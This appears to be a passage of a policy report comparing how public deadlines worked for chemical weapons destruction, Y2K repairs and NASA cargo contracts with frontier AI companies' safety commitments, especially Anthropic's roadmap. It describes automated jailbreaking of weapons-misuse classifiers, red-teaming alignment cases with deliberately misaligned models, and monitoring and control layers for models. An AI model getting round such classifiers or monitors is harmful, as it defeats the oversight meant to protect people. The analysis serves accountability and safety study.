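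Although the Pentagon could rebaseline its own programme, it couldn't quietly change the treaty deadlines. Kucia reports in *U.S. Chemical Weapons Program to Miss Deadline* that American officials had to tell the inspectorate they would miss the 45 per cent deadline and ask for more time. In 2006 they asked for the longest extension the treaty allowed, to April 2012, and admitted in the same speech that they did not expect to meet that date either. In December 2011 the treaty's members voted to let late states continue destroying their weapons under closer reporting, with only Iran voting against.

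The United States faced some embarrassment but no fines for missing its deadlines. The Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* notes that Russia and Iran used them to question American commitment to the treaty, at a time when Washington was accusing Russia and Syria of breaking it. By then Congress had set a final deadline of the end of 2023. The programme had missed most of its earlier deadlines but met this one when workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July of that year.

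### Repairing computers before 2000

Unlike the treaty deadline, the deadline for fixing the Year 2000 computer problem could not be extended. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of a year and might read 2000 as 1900, which could stop benefit payments or corrupt records. In February 1997 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, published a plan for repairing federal systems. The plan began with an awareness phase, followed by four phases with deadlines.

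| Phase | What agencies had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find the systems with date faults | June 1997 |
| Renovation | Change the software or databases | September 1998 |
| Validation | Test the changes | January 1999 |
| Implementation | Put the tested systems into normal use | March 1999 |

The final milestone was originally set for November 1999. In its report on progress to November 1997, OMB moved it eight months earlier, to March 1999, and moved the renovation deadline three months earlier. It did so because the old dates left little room for slippage and agencies needed time to run the repaired systems in real conditions. An agency could then miss the final milestone by several months and still finish before the fault appeared.

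Agencies needed the extra time. In late 1998, four of the 24 largest still had not finished the assessments due in June 1997, according to Route Fifty's *All critical government systems will be ready, Koskinen says* (1999). A tenth of systems missed the renovation deadline, and only 13 of the 24 agencies met the March 1999 implementation deadline. But by December, OMB reported that 99.9 per cent of the agencies' most important systems were ready.

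### The shrinking list of critical systems

That percentage covered only "mission-critical" systems. OMB let each agency decide which of its systems qualified, and the number of systems listed fell as the percentage rose.

| Data from | Mission-critical systems | Reported as compliant |
|---|---|---|
| August 1997 | 8,562 | 19% |
| November 1997 | 8,589 | 27% |
| February 1998 | 7,850 | 35% |
| May 1998 | 7,336 | 40% |
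| November 1998 | 6,696 | 61% |
| February 1999 | 6,399 | 79% |
| December 1999 | More than 6,000 | 99.9% |

An agency can raise the percentage of critical systems it has repaired by removing unrepaired ones from the list. Suppose it has 1,000 critical systems and has repaired 400, or 40 per cent. If it decides that 200 of the unrepaired systems are not critical after all, it has repaired 400 out of 800, or 50 per cent. If it removes all 600 unrepaired systems, it can report that it has finished.

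Between February and May 1998, the share of systems reported as compliant rose from 35 to 40 per cent, while the list lost 514 systems. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* reports 2,914 compliant systems in May, which would have been only 37 per cent of the February list. If none of the systems that left the list had been repaired, more than half of that quarter's improvement came from shortening the list.

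The effect was larger over a longer period. In February 1999 agencies had 5,045 compliant systems, equal to 79 per cent of the current list but only 59 per cent of the November 1997 list. Even 59 per cent is more than double the share in November 1997, so the agencies had clearly done a lot of real work. Using the older list is also a harsh way to measure progress, because agencies had retired some of the systems missing from the current list and may have repaired others before removing them.

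OMB's *5th Quarterly Report* (1998) attributed the fall to senior managers reconsidering what was critical and setting priorities. This was reasonable, since agencies could not repair everything in time and a payroll system matters more than a program that books meeting rooms. OMB also said that agencies were still repairing less important systems at a lower priority. But an agency that wanted a better score would have changed its list in the same way. Stephen Horn, the California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the work, was suspicious of the Defense Department and said in Government Executive's *Horn* (1999) that its numbers were "about as consistent as the stock market". The department's count stood at 3,695 in August 1997, fell within months and rose by 33 in 1999.

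A published list of the systems removed, with a reason for each, would have made it much easier to tell whether they were removed to reflect priorities or to game the milestone. OMB did at least publish the total every quarter, so anyone could check the arithmetic.

In early 1999 OMB began to measure whether essential public programmes would keep running, which was closer to the purpose of the repairs. It named 42 programmes, later 43, including food stamps and Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people. Each got a lead agency that had to work with states and companies to show that the whole programme would operate. This test was stricter because a fault in a state's computer could stop a family's food stamps from arriving even if the federal computers worked. By June 1999, federal systems had earned their best grade so far from Horn, but the programmes they supported had yet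 to pass, according to Government Executive's *Agencies' systems pass Y2K test, but programs fail* (1999). In November, with 40 days left, 18 of the programmes were still not ready.

### Grades, inspections and backup plans

Horn's subcommittee gave each large agency a letter grade. The government's overall grade was a D-minus in early 1998, a D that August and again in the year's last report card, a B-minus in June 1999 and a B-plus that November. The grades put a technical report into a form that newspapers could print and cabinet secretaries would notice. The Department of Energy said afterwards that the report cards had caught senior managers' attention and motivated them.

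Agencies reported their own progress to OMB, much as English ambulance services reported their own response times, but they also faced outside checks. Inspectors general, who audit departments from within but with some independence, examined the reports, and agencies hired contractors to retest systems. The Defense Department's inspector general and military auditors produced more than 200 reports, and GAO produced over 160 reports and testimonies. In April 1998, another GAO report titled *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) recommended that the government publish what an agency had to do to complete each phase, and that independent reviewers check the quarterly reports. OMB and the president's council on the problem adopted both ideas.

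OMB acknowledged in 1998 that reviewers had found faults in systems that agencies considered compliant, and had found them early enough for managers to act. But *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, an earlier GAO report, said that some systems on the compliant list had not been independently verified, and that reviewers had sometimes found serious problems in those they checked.

Agencies that fell behind had to report monthly as well as quarterly, and the chairman of the president's council attended their internal briefings. OMB also made funding for other computer projects depend on progress in fixing the date fault. The Department of Agriculture stopped all computer purchases over $25,000 except those for emergencies or the repairs. These measures put pressure on managers and freed money and staff for the work, which is roughly what the pit law's unused clause on diverting resources was supposed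 to do.

Perhaps the most useful consequence was that an agency had to have a contingency plan for any critical system that was behind schedule in two consecutive quarterly reports. Honest reports of delay therefore helped the people who depended on the system, because they led the agency to prepare in case it failed.

### Does the quiet New Year prove that the schedule worked?

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) reports that a ground station for military intelligence satellites failed, and the Defense Department used backup procedures until full service returned two days later. A system that warns pilots of dangerous winds stopped at eight sites for about two hours, an outage that could have mattered in severe weather. GAO judged that the government had met the challenge, and gave much of the credit to sustained oversight by Congress and the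 White House.

The quiet New Year does not prove that the repairs prevented a disaster, because the fault may have been less dangerous than people feared. Some of the evidence supports both explanations. By mid-February 2000, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from doctors and other providers who had not upgraded their systems. Unrepaired computers did fail, but the result was rejected claims rather than a disaster. Sceptics have pointed out that countries which spent far less than the United States also had a quiet New Year. The comparison is fair up to a point, but those countries may have benefited from American work. A Senate committee concluded that countries and companies that started late gained enormously from the experience of others.

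The history of the Federal Aviation Administration suggests that agencies would not have repaired their computers without a schedule, even to keep their own systems from failing. In January 1998, less than two years before the fault would appear, GAO found that the agency had no central programme for the repairs, an incomplete list of critical systems and no milestone dates. The agency set up a programme office in response and had made excellent progress by September 1999. However, GAO is not a neutral judge of its own advice, and it did not check agencies' explanations of their success. There is strong evidence that the government repaired thousands of systems and decent evidence that oversight sped up the work, but nobody can say how much damage this prevented.

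### Paying for results: NASA's cargo programme

By 2006 NASA was planning to retire the space shuttle and wanted private companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station. That August it chose two firms, Rocketplane Kistler and SpaceX, to share $500 million under its Commercial Orbital Transportation Services project. Each milestone had a fixed price, and GAO found that NASA paid a company only after it had completed the milestone. If the work cost more than the agreed price, the company covered the difference.

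Rocketplane Kistler missed its fourth milestone, a second round of private financing, in May 2007. After months of talks, NASA gave formal notice in September and ended the agreement in October. According to *Time Runs out for RpK; New COTS Competition Starts Immediately*, NASA planned to offer new bidders the $175 million it had set aside for the company within days. The official in charge said NASA had spent a year giving the firm every chance to succeed.

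Canceling a failing project is easier when other bidders are available. NASA still had SpaceX, which was up to date with its milestones, and it soon added a third company, Orbital Sciences. By 2011, the shuttle was about to retire, both companies were late, and GAO noted that the lack of alternatives had made their vehicles more important. NASA could no longer drop either company as easily, regardless of the terms of its agreements.

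The project received a further $300 million for extra milestones intended to reduce risk. NASA was buying more safety work on vehicles that were behind schedule, though a critic could call the money a reward for being late. SpaceX's capsule reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital's in September 2013.

The most common objection to paying by milestones is that the early ones can be too easy. A company could collect public money for financing rounds and design reviews before any flight had shown that its vehicle worked. A design review is close to an activity milestone. But young companies need cash before they can fly, and small early payments limit what the customer loses if a company fails. Rocketplane Kistler's fourth milestone was also a useful test, though it required no hardware. The firm had to persuade investors to risk their own money, so it could not meet the milestone just by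 giving NASA a better presentation.

The final milestones were demonstration flights, which are much harder to fake than reviews. NASA also bought regular deliveries under separate fixed-price contracts, as its Office of Inspector General describes, so SpaceX and Orbital had a reason to build something that would keep flying. Passing a milestone did not make their rockets reliable. Orbital lost a cargo flight in October 2014, and SpaceX lost one in June 2015.

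### One list of benchmarks, two sets of grades

Some results need more interpretation than whether a NASA capsule has arrived. In 2007 Congress listed 18 benchmarks for the government of Iraq, covering legislation, security and the economy, and asked for two assessments. GAO had to report whether Iraq had met each benchmark, while the president had to judge whether its progress on each was satisfactory. That September, GAO's *Securing, Stabilizing, and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007) found that Iraq had met three, partially met four and not met 11. Ten days later the White House rated progress as satisfactory on nine and unsatisfactory on seven (Snow, 2007, *Statement by White House Press Secretary Tony Snow*). Both assessments could be right, because a parliament can make progress on a law for years without passing it. A test of progress leaves much more to the verifier's judgement, and here the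 president was also defending the policy being assessed.

### What the successes had in common

Three successful programmes can't show how often similar schedules fail. It helps to check whether the programmes that went wrong lacked the features these three shared.

In each success, someone outside the team doing the work could refuse to accept the result. Foreign inspectors watched weapons being destroyed, auditors retested computers, and NASA could withhold payment. The pit law and the Navy's delivery rules give no outsider that power. But an independent verifier is not enough. The nuclear cleanup had outside regulators who could refuse a new date, and it still looked far more punctual than it was.

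The cleanup had no lasting public record of its delays. By contrast, the treaty deadlines remained on record however often the Pentagon revised its own plans, and OMB published its dates and totals every quarter. Year-2000 agencies could still improve their figures by shortening their lists, but Horn could see them do it and mock them. A programme doesn't need a perfectly fixed baseline if it has to show every change to people who are inclined to object.

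The successful programmes also allowed for delays rather than compromise safety. The chemical weapons programme ran 16 years past its original treaty deadline, the computer repair schedule included nine spare months, and NASA let its cargo companies fly late. Managers were still under pressure to finish, but they had less reason to skip a test. NASA's schedule before the Node 2 launch had no such room for delay.

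The size of the penalty seems to matter less than one might expect. Missing a treaty deadline brought mostly embarrassment. Some of the cleanup agreements threatened real penalties, but setting a new deadline could cancel them. The more effective consequences were small and hard to avoid: a withheld payment, a monthly report, a backup plan, or a public request for more time.

Finally, the goals did not change. A destroyed shell stays destroyed, and everyone knew when the date fault would appear. When GAO suggested applying the lessons of the computer repairs to other problems, OMB replied that the date fault was finite and had a fixed deadline, which made it much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. GAO accepted that the problem was unusual but thought many of the methods would carry over, especially strong central leadership. Both points seem right. Outside checks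 and public records would help almost any programme, but a milestone for a changing threat can be out of date by the time anyone meets it.

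## How have AI companies done against their own safety deadlines?

Frontier AI is a threat that keeps changing. Until recently, its developers set nearly all of their own safety deadlines and judged for themselves whether they had met them. Outsiders could check some of these promises in an afternoon but could not check others at all.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that states which AI risks the company tests for and which safeguards it will apply. They had until the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies signed later.

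Anyone could check online whether companies had met this milestone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks well before the summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within about a week of its opening. xAI released a draft on the opening day and promised a revised version within three months, but took six. Mistral AI was among the signatories that published nothing in time.

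A company could publish its safety framework on time and still promise very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks published by then against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. This is a demanding standard for a young industry, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods, but a company that copied the best practice from each of its competitors would have scored 54 per cent. All twelve frameworks scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk the company would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development.

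The pledge still gave outsiders a basis for criticism. In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking it. Google had opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March but published safety information about it only weeks later. The company said that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. It had labelled the March version "experimental", which made it unclear whether the model counted as delivered, as with the Navy's unfinished warships. Because the Seoul text asked companies to be open about their models' risks but set no date for doing so, the parliamentarians had to argue about what Google had promised. By contrast, anyone could check whether Mistral had published a framework by February.

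### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over four years. In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors.

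OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that summer to American senators who had asked about the promise. He said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This purpose was broader than the original one, since OpenAI could now count any computing it classed as safety work.

Outsiders could not settle the dispute because they didn't know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or how much the team had used. The company had also set no yearly targets. Because the promise covered four years, OpenAI could say until mid-2027 that it still had time.

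Anthropic has since reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic called this a conservative estimate and noted that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. The figure covers a single week that the company chose and measured itself, and it is a share of a different total, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 20 per cent. But if a company reported this measure every quarter, outsiders could follow the trend and ask about it.

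### From a promise to pause to a public roadmap

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy relied on capability-triggered commitments, which fall due when a system reaches a stated ability. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to add stronger safeguards. The company indicated that it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't add them in time.

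Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Its main argument is that one company can't control the overall risk, and that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Some of the most demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry.

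*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI policy institute GovAI, describes another problem with the old approach. Declaring that a threshold had been crossed could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund also note that earlier versions of the policy contained an escape clause for cases where a competitor went ahead without similar protections.

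Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced public Risk Reports and a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses how dangerous its models are. The Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates. These goals are weak date-triggered commitments. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress publicly.

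The policy allows the company to change the goals, but the company says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. It also promises to keep old versions of the roadmap available, a rule the American nuclear cleanup lacked for decades.

### The roadmap's record

The roadmap began with eight goals in February 2026. By 24 November, Anthropic had closed five of them and two project-specific goals it had added in April. The table compares the goals' original versions, archived on Anthropic's website under *Previous goals*, with the changes and grades in the roadmap's update log.

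| Original goal and date | Later change | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects, 1 April 2026 | None | None needed | Completed; logged on 2 April |
| List the parts of a highly secure research environment and estimate costs and timelines, 15 May 2026 | Moved on 5 May to 30 September | Wider security improvements took priority | "Broadly achieved", with physical security left aside |
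| Build a prototype of "provable inference", 30 September 2026 | Renamed "inference verification" | The old name suggested too narrow a method | Broadly achieved "in full" |
| Write an internal report on data retention, 1 April 2026, then set a new goal or decline to within six weeks | No new goal | Other internal processes would drive the work | Report completed on 29 March; goal closed on 5 May |
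| Publish proposals for policymakers, 1 July 2026 | None | None needed | Company counted its Advanced AI Framework as fulfilling the goal on 8 July |
| Make checks on Claude's alignment more systematic, 1 October 2026 | Reworded on 10 July | Described as a clarification | Retired on 19 October with a stated shortfall |
| Outperform human bug hunters with an internal method, 1 January 2027 | None | None needed | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

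Two of the entries leave it a little unclear whether Anthropic finished on time. The log lists the first set of security projects as under way a day after the deadline and the policy goal as fulfilled a week after, but it does not show when Anthropic finished either one.

### The goal that moved by four and a half months

The secure research environment is the clearest case of a changed date. It was meant to simulate, on a very small scale, how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical protection. The first phase, due on 15 May, required only an inventory of what the company would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

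Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It said it wanted to put the same resources into a broad programme of security improvements, which it expected to make its systems safer sooner. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

This resembles the renegotiated milestones of the nuclear cleanup, except that Anthropic left the old date and its reason public. The new date also fit the original February goal, which was for each project to produce a working answer within about six months of the April start.

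Keeping the old entries also helped readers recognize a later correction. After the change, the main text of the roadmap gave the wrong date, 15 September, and the error was still there in June. When Anthropic changed the date to 30 September in late July, it could have looked like a second delay, but readers could see from the May entry that the company was correcting a mistake.

The final grade is harder to assess. On 19 October Anthropic said that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had built prototype environments to find out how much strict security would reduce productivity, made an inventory of the controls it needed, and begun implementing them. It had not focused on the matching physical security because it had prioritized other work.

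A strict verifier might have given Anthropic more credit than it gave itself for its working prototypes, which went beyond the inventory and preliminary analysis that the first phase required. The verifier might also have marked the company down because the public entry contains no estimate of costs or timelines, which the goal required. Outsiders can't tell whether the company produced one. The archive labels the goal "Completed September 30, 2026", so anyone who read only the label would miss both the word "broadly" and the absence of physical security.

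By October, Anthropic was also planning to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". This may be a smaller project than the isolated research networks it had doubts about in May, but the log contains no explanation of how the two are related.

### Dropping the word "provable"

Anthropic's other security project was provable inference, a technique meant to show that an AI system's output came from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It would prevent an attacker who secretly altered a model from passing off its output as the original's. Anthropic promised a prototype by the end of September.

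Anthropic reported that its prototype ran on live systems and checked that outputs came from specific weights. While building it, the company also began signing all of its internal token traffic (the text fragments that models read and write), which caught one rare and harmless fault. The company then renamed the project "inference verification", on the grounds that "provable" suggested only one of several ways to gain high assurance.

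The new name makes a weaker claim than the old one, so it is more honest if the prototype falls short of proof. Japan's government did the opposite when it applied the familiar term "cold shutdown" to the damaged reactors at Fukushima. A sceptic could still say that the change softened the completion criterion just when the goal was being graded, because the original goal was to sign outputs "reliably, provably". It is also debatable whether Anthropic should have recorded that goal as achieved in full or as partly achieved by another method. Anthropic has not changed the name everywhere. In November, its *Frontier Red Team* page still listed a research post called "Progress on provable inference for large language models".

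### A goal that allowed either answer

Some business customers ask Anthropic not to store their conversations with Claude, which makes misuse harder to detect. In its roadmap, Anthropic summarized its goal for this problem as an internal analysis and new roadmap goals based on it. But the detailed version only committed the company to publishing a new goal, or announcing that it would not, within six weeks of finishing the internal report.

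Anthropic did what the goal's details required and finished the report three days early. On 5 May it announced that it would set no new goal, saying that it had already begun a major project to change how it kept data for some future models and that other internal processes would keep the project moving. But the report was internal and the work that followed from it has no public date, so an outsider who wanted to know in 2027 whether data retention had improved would have no milestone to check.

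One of the goals Anthropic added in October takes the same form. By 15 January 2027, the company plans to publish either a proposal for how governments could control the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. This is a reasonable way to treat an open question, since a company may learn that its idea was bad, but it also means Anthropic can miss the milestone only by publishing neither.

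### The alignment goal that Anthropic retired

The most important shortfall concerns alignment, the effort to make AI models do what their developers intend and not cause harm of their own accord. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a published document that it calls a constitution. By 1 October it aimed to keep the public version up to date, check a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, and examine Claude's behaviour systematically. This examination included a promise to "thoroughly red-team" its alignment arguments, which means looking hard for flaws in its own case that Claude was safe. One way to do this is to deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the tests detect it.

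In July Anthropic reworded the first part of its commitment, which had been to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. The 90 days now start only when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the updated text. Anthropic described this as clarifying the language. There is a case for the change, because a draft that no model has been trained on may not matter much to the public, but it also makes the deadline easier to meet, since the 90 days start later.

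On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, the company retired the goal. It said it had kept the constitution current and made interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, an important part of its assessments. It had tested its alignment arguments with deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively" as it had intended. It had also checked a sample of training data and then stopped doing so routinely, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later repeat found nothing either.

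Anthropic's reason for stopping the data check is plausible but incomplete. A check may find nothing because the data are clean or because the check is bad at finding problems. Anthropic could tell which by planting known violations and counting how many the check caught, the same idea as testing its assessments on a misaligned model. The public entry does not mention such a test.

"Retired" is also a strange grade, because by the original wording Anthropic met some parts of this goal and missed at least one. It had promised thorough testing and then admitted to doing less than it planned. In February it had been highly confident about the parts of the behavioural assessments that did not depend on interpretability, but only moderately confident about the interpretability work, keeping the constitution current and checking the training data. By its own account, the interpretability work went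 fairly well, but the broader testing fell short.

Anthropic said that it wanted to think about which alignment goals would be most effective, not that the goal was too hard, so it may not have broken its promise to avoid weakening goals merely because it can't meet them. But the roadmap now has no new dated goal for alignment, only the minimum promise to keep the public constitution up to date. On the same page, Anthropic says that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expects to be auditing alignment consistently by then.

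### Red-teaming and the value of a countable test

Automated red-teaming went much better. Anthropic's models have filters, called classifiers, that block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. The company pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, or ways around these filters. In February it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all these outsiders combined.

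The company finished nearly three months early. It compared an automated system with human submissions from bounties that ran between April and September 2026, making 24 comparisons across eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took between 24 and 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

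This result is stronger than a phrase like "broadly achieved" because a reader can see what Anthropic compared, how often the machine won and what would have counted as losing. The team also finished well before its deadline, though managers tend to aim for the last acceptable day.

The original goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covered only biological ones. Testing the same eight questions against three related filters also provides less evidence than testing 24 separate questions would, because a method that works on one generation of filter may well work on the next. Beating the best single submission in each comparison is slightly different from beating everything the participants found together, although Anthropic judged that its findings were more substantial in aggregate too. The company has promised a fuller account, which would let other researchers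 check that judgement.

Anthropic's larger aim for the method was to eventually stay ahead of attackers backed by hostile states. Outperforming paid volunteers is a sensible step towards that, but it is weak evidence of how the filters would fare against an intelligence agency. The company removed the milestone from the roadmap after meeting it.

### Setting, changing and grading the goals

Stelling and colleagues, who assessed the earlier frameworks, found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They argued that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is learning or backing down. Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Anthropic's roadmap. The old dates and wording are on record, most changes come with a reason, and almost every problem described above is known because Anthropic disclosed it.

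The roadmap has no outside verifier. Anthropic writes the goals, decides when to change them and grades the results. Williams and Freund wrote in March that the company would "effectively be grading its own homework". They had disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more positively, largely because they thought the roadmap and the Risk Reports made the company more transparent. They also preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise to pause that they doubted Anthropic would keep.

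Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was much less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and argued that the old safety levels had been valuable because they constrained the company. If Anthropic can rewrite its goals whenever it likes, readers have to trust it. He thought the roadmap had some good details but was mostly high-level and aspirational. In an earlier post under the same title, he credited the company with openly announcing that it would not keep its old promises, but argued that people had relied on them and that breaking them would make future agreements harder.

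The record so far partly supports both views. Anthropic changed goals when it saw fit, and one change removed a dated alignment goal that it had partly missed. But it reported the shortfall itself, which a company interested only in appearances would probably not have done. In August 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the company's Risk Reports, because they contained alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

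Anthropic has put some limits on its freedom to judge its own progress. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals in its Risk Reports. Anthropic will also pay an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had maintained a roadmap without assessing whether its alignment testing was thorough. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, but the policy doesn't require board approval for changes to the roadmap.

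Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show what a verifier might add. The February report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had much greater access to private data when it reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

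These reviewers were not fully independent of the company. Anthropic had the right to redact passages of another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), or block its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, the reviewers publicly disagreed with the company on questions where its own staff had reached a more reassuring answer. They assessed the company's claims about risk, and its grades on the roadmap would also benefit from outside review. Someone with access could quickly find out whether the missing cost estimate exists, or how far the alignment testing fell short.

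Williams and Freund also suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. That would prevent a goal from staying on the roadmap after everyone had left to work on something else. But outsiders need to see the figures to check such a commitment. OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge failed as a public commitment because they could see neither the total nor the share.

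### Did the dates change what Anthropic did?

Anthropic's main argument for the roadmap is that public goals work as a "forcing function". Safety projects often need several departments to cooperate, sometimes to the detriment of commercial work, and a public date helps staff prioritize them. The company says its earlier policy had this effect on the ASL-3 protections, which combine filters against weapons-related misuse with tighter security for model weights.

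Public deadlines could plausibly motivate a company even without a penalty for failure, much as letter grades motivated American agencies to repair their computers before 2000. The evidence from Anthropic's roadmap is mixed. When the secure research environment needed the same people as broader security work, Anthropic moved the date. It gave up an easy milestone ten days away in favour of work not due until July 2027. A company focused on its public record would have written a quick inventory instead. Moving the date was probably good for security, since NASA's managers got into trouble by refusing to move one, but it also means that the date did little to constrain the company's choices.

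Anthropic declined to set a new dated goal for data retention because it thought internal processes would provide enough pressure. If so, some of its other goals may not have needed a public date either. The early success with red-teaming doesn't settle whether public dates are needed, because nobody can know whether the company would have built the system without a deadline.

The goals still open are a harder test. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. It also aims to be "moving toward" a state by then in which it records all its critical AI development and uses AI to search the records for threats from attackers, employees or the models themselves. A company can move toward that state without getting close to it, so whether this goal counts as met may depend heavily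 on who judges it.

Anthropic's largest goal, due on 1 July 2027, is to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements. The share completed depends on what is on the list, as it did before 2000, when the number of government computers counted as critical shrank. Anthropic has so far added to its list, with new goals in October for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms. A record of the original items would help outsiders tell whether the company had raised its score by adding easy ones.

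### A delay that was not on the roadmap

As of 24 November, the update log on Anthropic's page had no entries after 19 October. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a larger change to its plans in an essay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

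If the account is accurate, Anthropic delayed its main programme to make time for safety work, which NASA failed to do before the loss of Columbia. But the roadmap gave no date for starting to train a model, so readers had no baseline from which to measure the six-week delay. The essay also didn't present the new work as progress on particular roadmap goals. It is hard to say how many of the 18,000 repairs count towards the list due in July, or whether the extra staff will produce the alignment testing that fell short in October.

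The next dated goal, due on 15 December 2026, is a policy proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies. Williams and Freund hoped in March that competitors would publish their own roadmaps, but no other leading developer appears to maintain a public list of dated safety goals with a log of every change. For most, the closest equivalent is now the set of deadlines that companies agreed with the White House on 3 December.

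## What deadlines and reports do governments set for frontier AI developers?

The December deadlines set dates for a voluntary agreement that was already two months old. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

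The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

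This design is reasonable because three of the layers are meant to check the first. But the accord had no dates, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it did not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company could therefore choose its own verifier and, in effect, its own completion criteria. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards.

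The US government has relied on promises like these before. President Biden arranged voluntary safety commitments with a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### The dates set on 3 December

On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six companies to set dates. (xAI is now listed among them as SpaceX.) The White House announced the results in a statement on X, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian news report. The table compares the five items with three of the parts a usable milestone needs: a completion criterion, a verifier and a public report.

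| What each company is to do | Date | Completion criterion | Verifier | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Weak: no size or powers stated | None named | None required |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Fairly clear: a contract exists | None named | None required |
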